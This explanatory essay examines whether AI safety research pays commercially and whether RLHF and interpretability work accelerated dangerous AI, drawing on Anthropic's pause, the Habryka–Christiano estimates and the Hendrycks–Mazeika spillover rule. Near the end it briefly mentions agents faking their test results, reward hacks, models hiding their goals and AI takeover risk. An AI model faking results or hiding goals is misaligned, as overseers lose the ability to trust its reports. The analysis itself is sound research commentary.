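But it is hard to know how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. By the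 same method, the less prominent 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research. These estimates cover capability, not revenue, but they suggest that Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the announcement was safetywashing. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Chips that aren't pretraining one model can do other work, so Anthropic gives up only the difference in value between the two uses, which outsiders can't see. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. A third pointed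 out that the staff transfers are better evidence of a real sacrifice, because people who have moved to safety teams are no longer making the next model more capable.

Even then, much of the work is not alignment in AE Studio's sense. Protecting a model's parameters from theft also protects the company's most valuable property, so it might have been worth doing for that reason alone.

Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they closed up 15.9%. One day's trading in a newly listed company is too little evidence to show that investors rewarded caution, as an advocate might claim. Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which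 may have excited buyers more than the delay did. Investors may also have taken the delay to mean that the next model would be very powerful, or hoped for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors as well. The rise does show that announcing a delay needn't hurt a company's share price, which matters because fear of investors is a common explanation for why companies don't slow down.

### Safety as a way to recruit

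Amodei's own account of how safety benefits a company, which he calls a "Race to the Top", has little to do with capability. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

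If this is right, a safety practice can be worth its cost because it attracts talented staff, even if no customer would pay for it. It would also explain why companies do some of the research that Delaney and colleagues found hard to justify by its use in products. They thought impressive interpretability work helps a company hire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

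Safety work also helps recruitment only if applicants can see and admire it. A famous paper or a publicly delayed release will attract people, but months spent testing an unreleased model may not. So the recruitment incentive corrects the bias towards products but adds a bias towards safety work that makes a good story.

Amodei doesn't claim that such forces are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf agreed with that warning in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but thought Amodei had missed its implication that his moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned. As evidence, he noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Mowshowitz, who is less categorical, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right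 thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. His view is hard to reconcile with the idea that doing the right thing is usually also profitable.

### Making safety pay by law

A government that wants companies to do unprofitable safety research can pay for it or change what is profitable. Amodei prefers the second approach. CyberScoop reports that he is most enthusiastic about rules that would stop developers from training or releasing new models until they have matching safeguards, because such rules would give companies a reason to build safer technology.

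The hidden-goals project cost $10 million and earned nothing, but a law could make the same project profitable by forbidding a company to release a model until it can show that the model isn't hiding its goals. If the model would bring in $50 million of profit a month and the project got it approved one month sooner, the project would be worth $50 million to the company, which would not need a grant to fund it. Anthropic's pause on general releases gives the company a similar reason to improve its misuse classifiers, for as long as it keeps to the pause.

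This is also what Elicit meant by creating windfalls through regulation. It differs from AE Studio's programme, which would reward companies that adopt good methods and leave the others alone. A reward has to exceed the cost of the safer method. A ban on release puts the whole value of the model at stake, and taxpayers pay only for enforcement.

The weakness of such rules is that someone has to decide when a safeguard is good enough. Lifland expects disputes over those judgements, given how little anyone knows about measuring the risk, and would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Companies would also look for the easiest evidence to produce that would satisfy the regulator, just as they have a reason to write easy evaluations. The regulator would need its own researchers who understood deception and loss of control well enough to reject a weak case. Companies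 have little reason to train people to work against them, so funding these researchers would be a sensible use of public money.

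## Has alignment research sped up the development of dangerous AI?

Advocates of the negative alignment tax are glad that RLHF made AI more valuable, but people who think powerful AI is coming too fast have reason to regret it. A chatbot that customers will pay for attracts investment, which funds chips and researchers. These bring forward the day when someone builds an AI that nobody can control, leaving alignment researchers and governments less time to prepare.

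Whether a technique does more harm than good depends on how much safety it adds and how much sooner it brings dangerous AI. As a hypothetical example, if a technique lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and each lost week of preparation raises it by 0.05 points, the technique is worth having unless it brings dangerous AI forward by more than 20 weeks. If it lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, the limit is two weeks.

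### Ten billion dollars

Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate the lost time in early 2023, in the comments below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of this to RLHF. He said he had been warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembered it, Christiano had replied that if this were true, companies interested in capability would already be working on it.

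Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable because he thought people would soon have found out how good language models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so if GPT-4 would have attracted the same investors, ChatGPT only made them invest a few months earlier. Christiano suggested asking how much investment had been moved forward, and by how long.

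Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding about the size of the industry. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this might vary by half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. By that estimate, the success of products accounted for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that. Christiano replied that he was probably happy to agree if investment was defined that broadly, since $10 billion was only 2 to 5% of the total.

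Another comment showed that Christiano's objection about adding up the credit for every cause of the AI boom was weaker than it looked. The squares of independent effects add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

### From dollars to weeks

Even after they agreed on the money, their estimates of the lost time were far apart:

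| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total | The same |
| Effect of each of those dollars, compared with other AI investment | No adjustment | 3 to 5 times as large |
| Would something else soon have had the same effect? | Yes, probably GPT-4 | Much less likely |
| How much earlier AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
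| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |

Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2 to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His estimate for the ChatGPT release as a whole was one to four weeks. Habryka expected a good part of the new money to go to companies trying to build AGI, whereas most AI investment pays for ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by 3 to 5 to account for this gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by also including a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies, and by assuming that the first investments would attract others. He said he had "huge uncertainty" about how much more a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI than a dollar spent on applications.

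The result also depends on total investment. One commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high, because a big technology company that invested $50 billion in a year would have to hire about 55,000 people. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 20% of the total, or 8 to 10 weeks at Christiano's rate, which falls within Habryka's range without any multiplier. But a smaller total would also make it harder to believe that one chatbot had attracted $10 billion to the industry.

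Neither estimate is for RLHF alone. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's estimate implies 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF. Christiano thought good dialogues and supervised training would have had much the same effect, so his figure for RLHF must be far lower. In a footnote added long after he published the post, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

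These numbers are all guesses, ranging from a few days to about four months. Even four months is short compared with the years that most people then expected before AGI. But Habryka also worried about effects that are hard to measure as lost time. ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google further into the race, and he thought they were less careful than the leading AGI companies and that their involvement would make regulation harder. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and that a run of startling AI products might make the public demand regulation.

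### Earlier danger, longer warning

Christiano also questioned whether bringing progress forward is always bad. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have kept underestimating AI while the underlying models improved, then caught up quickly once they noticed. He called this an overhang. For the same reason, he would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers who have been spending little can increase their spending very quickly.

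Suppose ChatGPT's release makes the world start taking AI seriously in month 0, and dangerous AI arrives in month 100. Without ChatGPT, the world starts taking AI seriously in month 12, and dangerous AI arrives in month 105. In this invented case, a critic will point out that ChatGPT brings the danger five months closer, while a defender will point out that it gives people 100 months of warning instead of 93.

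Christiano roughly estimated the size of this effect in an interview later in 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He guessed that if everyone slowed AI development by a year, faster progress afterwards would cancel half to two thirds of the delay. He still thought slower AI would be good on balance. He also thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good. But he thought it had done much less harm than a general acceleration of AI would, because governments were now preparing much faster. His defence of RLHF therefore doesn't depend on ChatGPT having been good for the world.

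### Christiano's case for having done the work

His main argument is that researchers need basic solutions before they can work on harder problems. Researchers would struggle to interest anyone in the ways RLHF might fail if nobody had built it, especially while existing models misbehave in simpler ways that RLHF would fix. Once RLHF exists, researchers can look for its failures in experiments instead of arguing about them. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts. In debate, for example, a model still has to learn from the verdicts of an expensive human judge.

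Christiano accepts that alignment contributes to other dangers. In the 2023 interview he described getting AI to do what people want as one part of AI technology, so improving it makes the technology as a whole more useful, including to a dictator who wants to depend on fewer people. Leaving AI unreliable would protect against such uses for a while, but he considered this one of the least efficient ways to get that protection. He thought people who wanted to slow AI should first restrict computing power or capability research. In the post he compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes will hurt more and the public will oppose them.

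He also argued that if the only reason to want slower AI were to leave more time for alignment, alignment research could never do net harm by speeding AI up. This is plausible for alignment research as a whole but not for every project. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of alignment progress but brings dangerous AI eight weeks closer, and the rest of the field would have produced 2 units in those eight weeks. The result is a net loss of 1 unit. By this measure, early work on RLHF did net good only if it produced more alignment progress than the rest of the field would have made in the time lost.

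Christiano also defended RLHF by arguing that someone would have developed it eventually. Habryka objected that people who worked on RLHF had told him it might well not happen without them. They had expected little acceleration because they doubted that RLHF would remove an important obstacle to selling AI. Christiano's defence also limits the credit that the early researchers can claim. If a company would have developed RLHF a year later, the early researchers sped up AI by at most a year and gained at most a year's start on the problems that come after RLHF.

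Christiano replied that he had wanted an early start, but he conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on models up to GPT-3. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to give interesting results on a model much smaller than the largest GPT-3, and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the most compelling argument that his work had achieved little was that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas that suited smaller models. This weakens the case for starting early, though the researchers still gained practical experience that they could use once the models were good enough.

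### Did RLHF lead to reasoning models?

Besides attracting investment, alignment research can speed up AI by producing methods that capability researchers reuse. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are language models that learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and RLHF was an earlier and very successful use of reinforcement learning on such models. Some of the techniques are the same; DeepSeek, for instance, penalised its model for drifting too far from a reference version, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

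Christiano's history of the early work suggests that skills and software carried over as well. In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried human feedback on an older kind of language model, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, started a bigger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training and scaling language models, since OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. By the time OpenAI began work on o1, it had years of experience with reinforcement learning on language models.

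Reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, whose distinctive part is a reward model that learns from people's preferences. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such a reward model. Christiano believed that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 even if RLHF had not existed. Rewarding a model for correct answers to math problems is a simple enough idea that someone like Schulman would probably have tried it.

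Even what should count as RLHF's influence is unclear. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers from its models that people had rated highest. Some commenters on Christiano's post called this a form of reinforcement learning, and others called it supervised training. A developer can teach reasoning in much the same way, by having a model write many solutions and training it on the ones that reach the right answer. Since OpenAI has not published how it built o1, outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI took from RLHF. A connection is likely, but there is no good evidence of how long reasoning models would have been delayed without RLHF.

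Christiano thought a better argument that safety researchers had done harm was that some of them had helped train large language models in the first place. RLHF gave them a reason to do so, because a model has to write reasonably well before it can learn much from people's preferences between its answers, as the disappointing prototype of 2017 suggests.

### From induction heads to a new architecture

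Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, provides a smaller but better documented case. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of language models that they called induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in a text. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and the name "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. This helps the model learn from its prompt.

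*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) turned the finding into a test for state space models. These are an alternative to the attention mechanism in transformers, which compares each word with the words before it. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary of the text. In the test, the model reads a string of symbols that contains a special marker followed by, say, the letter f. At the end the marker appears again, and the model has to answer f. The researchers gave the test to small models with two layers:

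| Type of model | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 |
| H3 | 100 |
| Attention | 100 |

Gated State Spaces and S4D were existing designs. The researchers designed H3 to fix the weakness the test had exposed, giving it a way to store recent symbols and a multiplication step to compare them with later ones. They reported that what they learned from the test also improved results on real language.

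The H3 researchers cite the work on induction heads and say that the test motivated their design, so there was clearly some spillover. It is harder to say how much time this saved them, because they also used a similar test that might have led them to the same weakness. In that test, called associative recall, a model has to remember several pairs of symbols. H3 has brought dangerous AI closer only if designs like it contributed to the most capable models.

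### A rule for safety research

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a rule to limit such spillovers. Researchers who claim to have made AI safer should measure both the gain in safety and any gain in general capability, which the paper calls a "capabilities externality", and show that safety has improved relative to capability. Researchers who want to be more cautious should try not to raise capability at all.

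Suppose model A scores 50 for safety and 50 for capability. One researcher turns it into model B, which scores 60 for safety and 50 for capability, and another into model C, which scores 60 for both. These numbers are invented, but Hendrycks and Mazeika make the same comparison. B is clearly safer than A. C is harder to judge, because a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user.

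Their real example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike anything in the training data. Image-recognition models tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, so a researcher could improve the safety score just by building a more accurate model. But some methods improve anomaly detection while hardly changing accuracy, and the rule favours those.

RLHF does badly by this standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that training language models on people's preferences in tasks such as summarising and writing code can amount to making them more intelligent in general, because "users prefer smarter models". They would rather have researchers teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They also recommend that researchers who want truthful models work on honesty and calibration, because making a model more accurate simply makes it more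 capable.

One objection is that safety researchers need more capable models to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of other people are already working on capability, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. Christiano's experience with debate supports this answer, since he needed a bigger model and the industry was going to build one anyway.

Christiano's own objection is that an alignment community that avoided everything useful might end up doing no engineering at all, and would then have great trouble putting its ideas into practice. It would also have trouble persuading other AI researchers, who tend to ignore speculative problems when nobody has dealt with the obvious ones. This is a good argument against the cautious version of the rule, but it has less force against the main version, which allows useful work as long as it advances safety more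 than capability.

The rule also misses some spillovers, because a researcher can measure what a method does to today's models but not what other people will think of after reading the paper. The study of induction heads didn't raise any model's score, so it would have satisfied even the cautious version of the rule. It contributed to capability later, when other people used the findings to design something new.

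### What alignment researchers think

In early 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and promised to donate $40 to charity for each participant, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Most respondents were under 30, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

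Most of the researchers rejected the statement that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capability, but they overestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with it. Researchers who wrongly expect disapproval may drop a promising project or keep quiet about its commercial uses. The researchers also misjudged one another's views on timing, since most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did.

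AE Studio interprets this to mean that alignment researchers think capability is advancing so fast that their work adds little to it. That would explain why more than 60% of them also supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. But a researcher could give the same answers while believing that alignment research speeds AI up considerably and is worth it. The statement was also easy to reject, since almost any research has some chance of advancing capability. AE Studio would have had to ask for an estimate of the speedup in weeks to learn whether the researchers agreed with Christiano or with Habryka.

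The respondents also had a personal interest in the answer, because they were paid to do alignment research. The survey helps correct their impressions of one another, but it is weak evidence about how much their work has accelerated AI.

### Christiano in 2026

Christiano now thinks there is much less time. In 2023 he put the chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 at about 15%. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies proceeded at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

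He wants the leading companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, a company that found its new model was dangerous might be unable to slow down safely, because China could steal the model or the methods and carry on. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes the proposal as a pause on "certain kinds of algorithmic progress". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the pause should last until both alignment and security are ready, and companies should focus on them in the meantime.

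In the interview, Christiano discusses how developers might control a superintelligence. He expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders, the systems that score a model's work during training, will help for the next few generations of models. Both alignment methods also have commercial value. An agent that stops faking its test results is worth more to customers, and a better grader lets a developer train agents on more kinds of work. But Christiano doesn't think any current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He says the companies are mainly hoping that AI will solve the problem for them during a period of very rapid progress.

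This is compatible with what he wrote about RLHF in 2023. He said then that better versions of it would keep making AI more useful and would face the same objection about speed, but he tentatively supported working on them. The biggest change since then is how much a few weeks might matter. He had argued that bringing ChatGPT forward by a week did little harm because so few people were working on AI risk in 2018. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when AI was close to being dangerous. If AI is now at that point, losing a month is much worse than it was in 2018.

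A pause would also have to account for research that advances both alignment and capability. A better grader improves alignment, but it is also algorithmic progress that makes the next model more capable. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving, who started OpenAI's early RLHF team for language models, supports a pause in which a company stops its capability research and moves the staff to "work on alignment and product". This pause would be easier to begin because the company would define it to suit its existing teams. But RLHF was both alignment work and product work when it helped turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, so a pause on these terms could allow another technique like it.

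An alignment discovery might now speed up AI without attracting new investors. Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is doing more and more of AI development. An agent that understands what researchers want and reports its results honestly is a better assistant both for alignment research and for building the next model. During a pause, a company could decide which of these jobs to give it, but without a pause the agent would probably do both.
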